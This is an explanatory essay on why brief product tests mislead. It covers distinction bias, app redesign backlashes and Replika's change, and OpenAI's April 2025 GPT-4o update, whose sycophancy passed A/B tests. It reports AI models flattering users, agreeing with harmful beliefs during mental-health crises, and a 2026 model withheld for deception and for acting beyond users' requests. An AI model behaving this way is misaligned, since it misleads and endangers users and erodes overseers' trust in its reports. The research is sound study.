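Brief tests also differ from ordinary use because they often put two products side by side, whereas people at home usually have only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, call these two situations joint evaluation and separate evaluation. They argue that people in joint evaluation overestimate how much a difference will matter once they have only one of the options.

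In their example, a man chose between two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair looked good with his furniture and the other was ugly. In the shop's listening room, he could hear that the ugly pair sounded slightly better, so he bought it. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he could see the speakers every day, and he soon moved them to the basement.

In one of their experiments, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each. The other students each saw only one figure. Everyone rated their happiness from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

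| Copies sold | Students who compared all four | Students who saw only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Among students who could compare sales figures, selling 240 copies instead of 80 raised happiness by 5.2 points. Between the groups who saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points, too small to be statistically significant. A student who sees only "80 people have bought your book" has no standard for judging the number and is pleased to have sold some. Selling nothing is clearly bad even without a comparison, so the gap between 0 and 80 copies was large in both columns.

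Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 sales versus 160, but usually not the difference between something good and something bad. Comparison also has less effect when the scale is familiar. When they replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, the two sets of answers were almost the same, because students know how good a B is without seeing an A.

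Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, replicated the poetry result, which concerns imagined feelings, in a larger study of 824 people recruited online. They did not replicate a second experiment, which involved a real task. In the original, Hsee and Zhang had found that people expected to enjoy reading 25 pleasant words more than reading 10, although those who read the longer list were no happier. In the new version, people copied and pasted the words, and those who compared the tasks did not consistently overestimate the difference.

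An experiment by Hsee and Zhang with 243 students in China provides stronger evidence about real choices. Some students chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one of the two combinations without knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a failure with the larger chocolate rated the experience −0.71 on average, and those who wrote about a success with the smaller one rated it 2.41. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed the experience.

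People can therefore choose the option they will enjoy less. The experience lasted only minutes, so boredom can't explain the result. The error came from comparing the options, and a longer comparison might not have fixed it. A company worried about this bias could give each person one product and ask how much they like it, even in a short test. If it is worried that people will tire of the product, it needs a longer test.

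Distinction bias doesn't explain the anger over New Coke very well either. If a small difference in sweetness stands out only when people taste two drinks side by side, those who drank New Coke by itself should hardly have noticed the change, but some were upset enough to write to the chief executive.

### What carries over to chatbots

The food studies best support the idea that longer use can reverse a preference when two products are close, and GPT-4o and GPT-5's chat model were close in blind tests. A lead of a few percentage points could plausibly disappear or reverse after a month of use, but a very large lead in a brief test would be much harder to reverse. The research gives no reason to expect any change to favour GPT-4o in particular.

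Paid evaluators also resemble people in tasting booths. Shi and colleagues asked tasters whether qualities such as sweetness were too strong or too weak, and the same people found far more faults in the booth than at home. Wendin and colleagues likewise got long comments at the test site and very few from people's homes. Someone paid to rate a chatbot's reply for tone, length and emotional intelligence will probably notice faults that they would ignore when asking for help with dinner. The closer reading may still be useful, since an invented fact is a fault even if the user doesn't notice it.

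Side-by-side tests of chatbots are joint evaluations, so distinction bias could make small differences in length or polish count for too much. A voter may prefer an answer because it has two more examples than the other, even though a user who saw only the shorter answer might find it adequate.

The people who protested in August 2025 had used GPT-4o for months and remembered it, so their judgment of GPT-5 was not purely separate evaluation. In Hsee and Zhang's account, people without a direct comparison judge an experience by whether it falls above or below a reference point. If GPT-4o's warmth had become that reference point, a slightly cooler reply from GPT-5 could have felt cold to a regular user, while a newcomer would have found the same reply friendly. Nobody has tested this explanation on the protesters, but it would help explain why regular users were so angry when strangers had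 only a small preference.

Sweetness in New Coke is a poor analogy for flattery in GPT-4o, because the public wanted the less sweet drink back, while GPT-4o's users wanted the more flattering model back after more than a year of exposure. If people tired of flattery as Gladwell thinks they tire of sugar, the most devoted users of GPT-4o should have been the first to welcome a change. Some people may well tire of flattery, but neither New Coke nor the research on snack bars can establish that, and experiments with repeated chatbot use are a better guide.

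A can of cola also tastes much the same as the last one, whoever opens it. A chatbot's answer depends on the question, the conversation so far and sometimes what the system has stored about the user, so two people who use the same model for a month may have very different experiences. A single reply is therefore a poor sample of a month's conversations, whereas a sip contains the same liquid as the rest of the can.

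Boredom is harder to predict with a chatbot than with food. Zandstra's families ate the same sauce every week, whereas a chatbot user can ask about tax on Monday and a poem on Tuesday, even if the model keeps using the same stock phrases. The decline was slower among people who could choose their sauce, so a choice of models might also keep users content for longer. However, picking a flavour for dinner is a much smaller decision than picking a model to confide in.

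Chatbots also differ from colas because they give advice, which can mislead people about their marriage or their symptoms. Cola companies can reasonably treat enjoyment as the main test of flavour because a cola doesn't carry that risk. Even if a month-long home test found that people were happiest with a model that always took their side in arguments with their partners, the AI company would still need to find out what happened to the relationships.

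## Backlash against redesigned software and companion apps

Apps are a closer comparison to AI models than cola is, because a company can change an app for everyone overnight and then see how they use it. The first days of protest are weak evidence that the new version is worse, since people start petitions and threaten to leave even when it isn't. Their behavior over the following months is better evidence.

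### Facebook's News Feed

Until September 2006, Facebook users had to visit each friend's profile to see what that friend was doing. News Feed, launched on 5 September, showed users their friends' profile changes on their own home page. It showed only information that friends could already look up, but a student's break-up could now appear in front of everyone they knew.

Facebook had only about 10 million users at the time. The Harvard Crimson reported that the leading protest group had 284,000 members when the press first covered it on 6 September, and Time put it at more than 745,000 by that Friday. Ruchi Sanghvi, who helped develop News Feed, later said that about 10% of users had threatened to delete their accounts or boycott the site (Ingram, 2016, *How Facebook's Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*). Time was unimpressed because joining the group took less than a minute.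 World Economic Forum (2016) coverage pointed out that News Feed also made it easier for its opponents to find one another.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologised within days and added privacy controls. Users still couldn't turn the feeds off entirely, according to Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed*. By 14 September, the Associated Press was reporting that the protests had subsided.

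*Privacy as information access and illusory control* (Hoadley, Xu and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of staff and students at a large American university, conducted a month after News Feed launched. Of the 172 Facebook users who replied, 68% said they had first reacted negatively, and 49% were still uncomfortable with the information that News Feed provided. The two figures come from different questions, and the first relies on memory, so the drop is only weak evidence that users had calmed down. Half had changed their privacy settings, and more than half were less willing to reveal things about themselves online. None said they had closed their account, although people who had left Facebook may not have answered a survey about it.

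Users' objection to Facebook's News Feed was reasonable, and it had not disappeared after a month. Hoadley and colleagues attribute it to users feeling they had lost control over who would see what, and think the outcry would have been much smaller if News Feed had launched with the privacy controls. Facebook fixed part of what users were complaining about, although the story is often told as one about users who didn't know what was good for them.

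People eventually accepted News Feed. Users went on to spend much more time on Facebook, according to the World Economic Forum, and by 2016 more than 1.5 billion people used the feed. That growth is hard to credit to News Feed alone, because Facebook opened to the general public three weeks after the feed launched. Most of the 1.5 billion had never used the site without it. More time on Facebook also doesn't prove that people were better off, just as heavy use of a flattering chatbot wouldn't.

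### Snapchat's redesign

In early 2018, Snap reorganised its messaging app Snapchat to separate friends from celebrities and publishers, and began ordering the list of friends by algorithm. Austin and Nusca reported in *Is Snapchat’s Redesign Brilliant or a Blunder?* (2018) that the change had made features harder to use and that more than a million people signed a petition to reverse it.

The petition drew a much smaller share of users than the Facebook protest. Its million signatures came to about 0.5% of Snapchat's 191 million daily users, whereas the main group against News Feed had about 7% of Facebook's users. Yet Snapchat's redesign did more lasting damage. Daily users fell to 188 million in the second quarter, the app's first decline, according to 9to5Mac's *Snapchat blames controversial redesign for its first-ever decline in active users* (2018). The share of users who protest is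 evidently a poor guide to how bad a change is.

On a call with investors that August, Snap (2018) said that its number of monthly users was still growing. It attributed the drop in daily users mainly to existing users opening the app slightly less often, which it blamed on disruption from the redesign. Snap had some reason to prefer this explanation, since it could fix a redesign more easily than stop Instagram from taking its users.

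Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, was franker with employees. In a September memo that Heath (2018) published, he wrote that the company had "rushed our redesign, solving one problem but creating many others". The new list made it harder to find the right people to talk to, and the company hadn't had time to make it fast. He had recently tried an old version of Snapchat on an iPhone 4 and found it "way faster" than the current one on an iPhone X. Snap had expected complaints from influencers, whose posts had moved down the screen, but the bigger problem was that ordinary users found it harder to reach their friends.

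Snap had begun to reverse parts of the redesign in May, when it put messages back in chronological order and moved friends' Stories, their temporary public posts, out of the message list. Daily users still fell to 186 million that autumn and did not pass their old peak until the second quarter of 2019, when they reached 203 million. By then Snap had also rebuilt its Android app and released some very popular face filters, so it is unclear how much the reversal contributed to the recovery.

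### Replika's change of character

Replika is a companion app in which each user talks to one AI character, often for months or years. In early February 2023, the company removed erotic roleplay without telling users first. Characters that had long been users' partners began to refuse their sexual advances. Only paying users had access to erotic roleplay, but some free users also said that their Replika's personality had changed.

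Researchers at Harvard Business School collected all 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit communities in January and February 2023 and used language models to classify their mood. Before the change, users wrote an average of about 23 negative posts and 24 positive ones a day. Afterwards they wrote 141 negative posts and 60 positive ones a day. Some of this increase came from users posting more overall, but the daily share of negative posts also rose by 11 percentage points, while it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases that suggested mental distress rose from 4 to 63.

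The researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it to losing their Replika altogether, so the labels are only rough. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly the rest of the month, but the data stop there. In late March, Replika gave the old version back to people who had joined before February. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". The Reddit data can't show whether restoring the old version ended the grief.

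The Harvard team also ran experiments, which better separate the effects of a worse companion from those of change itself. In one, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

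| Imagined update | No way back | Original version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

When the companion had turned cold, the option to go back reduced users' mourning by about 12 points, but they still mourned far more than users whose companion hadn't changed. Among people with an unchanged companion, offering the old version nearly doubled mourning, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. So a company that restores an old model after a bad update should not expect all its users to feel as if nothing had happened.

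In another experiment, 302 users imagined an upgrade to their companion. Average mourning was 21.4 when the companion got better at understanding language and emotion, compared with 13.9 when nothing changed. It rose to 40 when the upgrade instead let the companion talk to thousands more people and love more than 600 of them. Users rated both upgraded companions as more capable.

Participants expected to feel a little grief even if the companion only improved, but much less than if it became cold or they had to share it. This is evidence against the idea that people attached to an AI will object equally to any change. But the participants were only imagining these changes, and people can be bad at predicting their own feelings.

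### Why people object to changes that are no worse

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. In a study published in 1991, the economists Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a reliable supply, and the other had frequent power cuts. In the first group, about 60% wanted to keep their supply, and only 6% chose the other group's, even with a 30% discount. In the second group, 58% wanted to keep their supply, and only 6% would pay 30% more for the reliable one. Some of the second group may have bought candles and generators and so minded power cuts less, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone in the study started with the supply that suited them best. If the same bias affects chatbot users, people who began with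 GPT-5 would object to being moved to GPT-4o.

Loss aversion means that a loss feels larger than an equal gain. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked how much money they would want for it. They asked other students, who had no mug, how much money they would accept instead of getting one. Both groups were choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash, but the median price was $7.12 for the owners and $3.12 for the others. By this logic, a new model that is slightly better at coding and slightly worse at conversation could seem like an even trade to a newcomer and a clear loss to someone who already has the old one. The size of the effect is disputed. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap disappeared when participants had practice and clear instructions.

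A redesigned product also works less well for people while they relearn how to use it. In a 1956 US government study, ten typists switched from QWERTY to the Dvorak keyboard layout and needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. A typist who complained in the second week that the new keyboard was slower would have been right, but the complaint couldn't have settled which layout was better in the long run. Dvorak did not turn out to be better in this study, since a matching group of QWERTY typists improved faster with further practice. Someone who spent a year learning how to prompt GPT-4o could likewise be right that a new model works less well for them at first, but that wouldn't settle which model is better in the long run.

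Reactance, which Lai used to explain the GPT-4o protest, is resistance to losing a freedom. The best field evidence comes from a study of laundry detergent. Miami banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, but Tampa did not. Mazis (1975) compared women in the two cities and found that those in Miami thought more highly of the banned detergents. The detergents were the same in both places, so the ban seems to have improved people's opinion of them. However, women in Miami had also been using phosphate-free detergents. These may have cleaned less well, which would also have made the women value the banned ones more, so the study can't fully separate reactance from a real drop in quality.

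Reactance is also the easiest of these reactions for a company to avoid. Research reviewed by Lai suggests that people adapt better when they can opt in to a new version than when the company imposes it.

### Telling a passing reaction from a real fault

All four mechanisms depend on having used the old version, so they should weaken as people get used to the new one and should not affect people who never used the old one. A real fault in the new version, however, should keep annoying people, including newcomers.

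| Sign | News Feed | Snapchat | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did complaints fade? | Mostly, after Facebook added privacy controls | Unclear, because Snap kept changing the design | Not by the end of February |
| Did new users share them? | Apparently few did | Retention of new users over 35 improved | No data |
| Did usage fall? | No sign of it | Yes, by about 2% in one quarter | No data |
| Did restoring the old version end the protest? | Facebook never restored it | Partial reversal, slow recovery | No measurement after the restoration |

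None of these signs is reliable on its own. Complaints can fade because the company quietly fixed the problem or because the unhappiest people left. They can also continue after a good change if a movement forms around them. Customers may return permanently to a restored product out of loyalty, as they did with Coke.

New users are the most useful group to study because they aren't used to the old version. But companies choose which figures to publish. Snap told investors that it was keeping over 8% more of its new users aged over 35 than before, but didn't say what had happened among new teenagers. New users also have no earlier version to compare with. Someone who has only used GPT-5 might find it perfectly friendly and still prefer GPT-4o after trying both, so a fair test would need to give new users both models.

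Falling usage is strong evidence that something is wrong, but steady usage is weaker evidence that all is well, because unhappy users may stay. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", or leaving, and "voice", or staying to complain. People tend to complain when leaving would mean losing too much. A Facebook user who left in 2006, for example, lost touch with friends who stayed. Leaving ChatGPT is easier, though perhaps not for someone who feels that their companion exists only there.

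These cases are also famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often a protest is justified. Facebook's developers told the News Feed story at a tenth-anniversary celebration, which probably wouldn't have happened if the feature had failed. They may also have exaggerated the protest in memory. One recalled waking up to a protest group of more than a million people, but the press had counted 284,000 on the first day. If a company gives in after a week, nobody finds out whether people would have got used to the change, and most redesigns that annoy a few thousand people never make the news. To learn how often complaints prove right, a researcher would have to list every major change at several companies in advance and follow them all.

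By these signs, the case of GPT-4o is mixed. Complaints continued after the first shock and after the model's return, although later routing meant that subscribers had not fully got it back. ChatGPT's total audience kept growing, but new users could have hidden the departure of people who missed GPT-4o. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would need to publish the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o and how much GPT-4o's heaviest users used ChatGPT before and after August 2025. It would also help to know how many people who subscribed after August and had never used GPT-4o tried it from the menu and kept choosing it, because habit and resentment could not explain their preference.

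## Live tests on users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than four months before the GPT-5 launch, users objected to a ChatGPT update for nearly the opposite reason. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people more than the version it replaced, then withdrew it after a weekend of complaints. The new version had done well in an A/B test with live users. Such a test is closer to a home-use test than to a tasting booth, so its result should have been fairly reliable.

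### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and OpenAI says each had looked beneficial by itself. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

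A modest shift in how reward signals are weighted can make a model flatter users more. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below a plain one on the main signal and 2 points above it on the thumbs signal. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the thumbs signal for 20%, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. Under the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with β = 3, a model that flattered people 20% of the time before training would do so 7% of the time with the first weighting and 31% with the second.

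Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down when something annoys them, but if those who click thumbs-up are mostly people who enjoy praise, the ratings will overrepresent their taste.

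*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users. A version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

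The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it praised users excessively and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was good, and later called the release "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal review, but OpenAI's version makes the mistake look more forgivable.

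None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B test was a poor substitute because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn those ratings. If they favour flattery, a more flattering model will do better on that measure.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

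### Why the result reversed

The April 2025 GPT‑4o update is the clearest case of a short-exposure artifact in an AI model. A brief live test favoured the new version, but OpenAI rolled it back within days of releasing it to everyone. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

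However, the evidence that people in general disliked HH is weaker than the evidence that testers liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI did not publish their average ratings or return rates after the release. Most of them may have still liked HH or not noticed a difference. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

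The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the short-exposure explanation either. Complaints started almost immediately, so users didn't need weeks to tire of the flattery. OpenAI hasn't said how long its A/B test ran, but some of the testers may well have used HH for longer than the people who were complaining by Sunday. The test results may have differed from the complaints because of what OpenAI measured, since a person can give a pleasant reply a thumbs-up and still say, if asked, that the model has become ridiculous.

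Public release also let people compare the replies they got. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Someone in an A/B test who is told that their business plan is brilliant can't easily find out that the model praises everyone's plans. People may value the praise much less once they know this, which would explain how the same flattery could please testers and annoy the public.

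Loss of choice is a less likely explanation. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did little to announce it, apart from a post by Altman on X. Many users would have noticed the flattery without knowing that the model had changed, and they complained about specific replies.

The April protest suggests that there is a limit to how much flattery users want, but it doesn't show that they want none. The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, had been the default for about a month without provoking a rollback, even though it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

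This matters for the later dispute about GPT-5 because the GPT-4o that ranked highly on Arena was also a March 2025 version, so it was probably GG or something close to it. Its small lead over GPT-5's chat model may therefore be partly due to flattery. Users could consistently dislike HH and miss GG, since someone can enjoy encouragement but find fawning unbearable. Or the people who complained in April may have been mostly different from those who protested in August.

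### When a worse product scores higher

An A/B test can reliably show that a new version raises a number, but the company has to decide whether a higher number is good. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users in one experiment very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant than the results.

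Bing's managers wanted a larger share of all searches, so the experiment appeared to be a success. To explain what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of searches into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a person has ten sessions a month with two searches in each, for a total of 20. If a bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22, a 10% increase. If the person then gets frustrated and has only nine sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8. A short test could easily end before the total falls.

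Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main measure, because satisfied people come back more often. Searches per session should usually go down, as long as people are finding what they need. Conversation length is similarly ambiguous for chatbots, since a long conversation can mean that the user is interested or that the model has repeatedly answered the wrong question.

But HH also did well on the closest equivalent of the recommended measure, since people who used it were more likely to return each day. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable for a search engine, which people mostly use when they want to find something, but less reasonable for a product that can also act as a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had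 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Some of the users they describe would count among the most satisfied by return rate, because they came back daily for many hours while the chatbot agreed with whatever they believed.

Lambert thinks the April update was an honest mistake, not an attempt to increase engagement, and reports that people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. But the Times investigation found that by April the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. If the people choosing between candidate models judge them by engagement, they can select a more engaging model even when the staff who trained it weren't aiming for that.

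Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measures they were meant to improve, so experienced staff were often wrong about their own products. OpenAI's tone team was right about HH, but that doesn't show that companies should trust their experts over their data. Nobody has published a count of how often testers thought a model felt off and users were fine with it.

### Novelty and dislike of change

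A good measure can mislead for a while after a product changes. A **novelty effect** occurs when people try something because it is new and then lose interest. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new window, users were probably surprised and clicked it several times to see what would happen. Some of the increase in clicks soon disappeared, but the long-term effect was positive.

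The opposite is a **primacy effect**, in which experienced users do worse until they get used to the new version, like the typists who switched to Dvorak. A company that stops the test too early will reject a change that people would have come to like. Kohavi and colleagues suggest checking for either effect by looking only at new users or leaving out the first week.

It is easy to see these effects where none exist. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from a test in which both groups received the same product, yet the supposed new feature seems to start badly and improve every day, as if users were warming to it. Early results are noisy, and they drift towards the true value as more people join the test. If equal numbers join each day, the first-day estimate is about 4.6 (√21) times as uncertain as the three-week estimate. When a change has no effect, its first-day result has a 67% chance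 of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of three-week results.

In thousands of experiments, the Microsoft team found none in which novelty or primacy effects had turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. This makes it less likely that HH's appeal was a novelty that wore off. It is more plausible that OpenAI measured the wrong things, and if so, running the same test for another two weeks might not have helped. However, Microsoft mostly tested search pages, which people don't form relationships with, so its finding may not apply to chatbots.

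Running a test longer makes most measures more precise because it brings in more users. At Bing, however, a month of testing barely improved the precision of sessions per user, because the gap between heavy and light users widened as the test went on. So to detect a small change in how often people return, a company has to include more people in the test, which exposes more of them to a version that may be bad for them.

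The effects of a bad version can also outlast it. After a bug gave some Bing users a very poor experience, their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. A company that uses the same people in its next experiment may mistake these lingering effects for effects of the new change.

### How Google measured slow learning

Google's search team used these lingering effects to find out whether people who see too many bad advertisements learn to ignore all of them. An ordinary A/B test would miss this because showing more ads brings in more money immediately, while the learning takes months. Running the test for longer isn't enough, because the immediate effect of the extra ads is much larger than the effect of learning and varies with the season and with other changes to the site.

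Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by following the test with a period in which both groups saw the same thing. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while another sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group now clicks on 5% fewer ads, it has learned to ignore ads, because the extra ads are gone and can't be causing the difference directly.

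The drawback is that the company has to wait months for an answer. To follow the learning as it happened, the team also selected a new third group each day. These people had previously seen the usual number of ads and saw the extra ads for only that day. Each day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads, so a difference in how often they clicked came from the long-term group's earlier experience.

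After each of ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curves were roughly exponential and had the same rate. If, for example, half of the remaining change took place every 30 days, only about 28% of the eventual change would have happened after two weeks. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. People clicked less after bad ads and more after good ones.

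Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The team reports that this was good for both users and the business. They were describing their own success, but they worked on Google's ads and still argued for showing fewer of them. They also used the long studies to build a model that predicts slow effects from the results of a short test, so that Google didn't have to wait three months before every decision.

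The same design would suit chatbots. A company could give one randomly chosen group a warmer model for three months and another group a plainer one, then give both groups the plainer model and compare their reactions. If the first group rated it lower, that would support the idea that regular users judged GPT-5 against the warmth they were used to from GPT-4o. Comparing the first group with a third that had the warmer model for only a day would show whether people tire of it or come to depend on it. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the April update mentions a test like this.

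This test would be harder to run than Google's. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, so both the model's behaviour towards a person and the person's feelings about the model can change during the test. Affection for a chatbot is also much harder to interpret than clicks on ads. If people missed the warm model afterwards, that wouldn't show it had been good for them, so the researchers would also need to measure something like the quality of people's decisions.

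### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to consider problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. This policy would have stopped the April update. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite volunteers to try some models early, and give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

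OpenAI began measuring sycophancy, and GPT-5 scored much lower on it than GPT-4o. But the commercial reasons for favouring an agreeable model remained. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Making a product more useful can increase daily use, but HH had increased it too.

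Better evidence of a change comes from 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend. The evaluation could block a model before the company's own staff used it. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

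Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two other areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had done. The decision to scrap the release was close to the reverse of OpenAI's decision about HH, when good results had outweighed doubts about behaviour.

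The May 2025 promise may not deserve much credit. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A model that takes unauthorised actions can also cause damage that a company would be blamed for immediately, whereas one that is slightly too agreeable may attract more users. OpenAI has not reported blocking a model mainly because it was too flattering. Blocking such a model after users had loved it in the A/B test would be a harder test of the promise.

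## Experiments on flattery, warmth and repeated use

OpenAI's April update did well with testers and badly with the public, but the company has published too little data to show why. Academic researchers have tested flattery and warmth in more controlled experiments. They vary how agreeable or affectionate a chatbot is, randomly assign people to different versions, and measure what people think of the chatbot and what they do afterwards. A few of these trials lasted weeks.

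### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

The claim that human ratings reward sycophancy comes mainly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). Sharma and colleagues described pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection using 23 features. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted 71% of raters' choices in held-out data, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. All else equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

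In practice, an agreeable answer may also be less accurate and lose for that reason. This fits the modest overall preference for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found in the same collection. They also found that the preference depends on how much the user has at stake. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer shrank from 12.5 points when stakes were low to 2.9 when they were high, but among Chatbot Arena's voters it grew from 7.8 points to 16.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were only playing the part of users, so people may want agreement most when the question is serious and their own.

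Models may also pick up much of their sycophancy before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, when a model has only imitated example answers, each model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose rate of siding with users' opinions rose from 82% to 93% after a final stage of training on answers that a program can check.

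Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also conclude that the behaviour doesn't come from preference training alone. But they found that base models seldom drop an answer when the user objects, while Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned correct answers more than half the time. Base models can barely hold a conversation, so small differences in the test could produce either result. Neither study fully rules out human preferences as the source, because if chatbots wrote some of the example answers, those chatbots' own preference training may have carried over.

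In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. On posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a single reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat each person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The table gives the estimated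 effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

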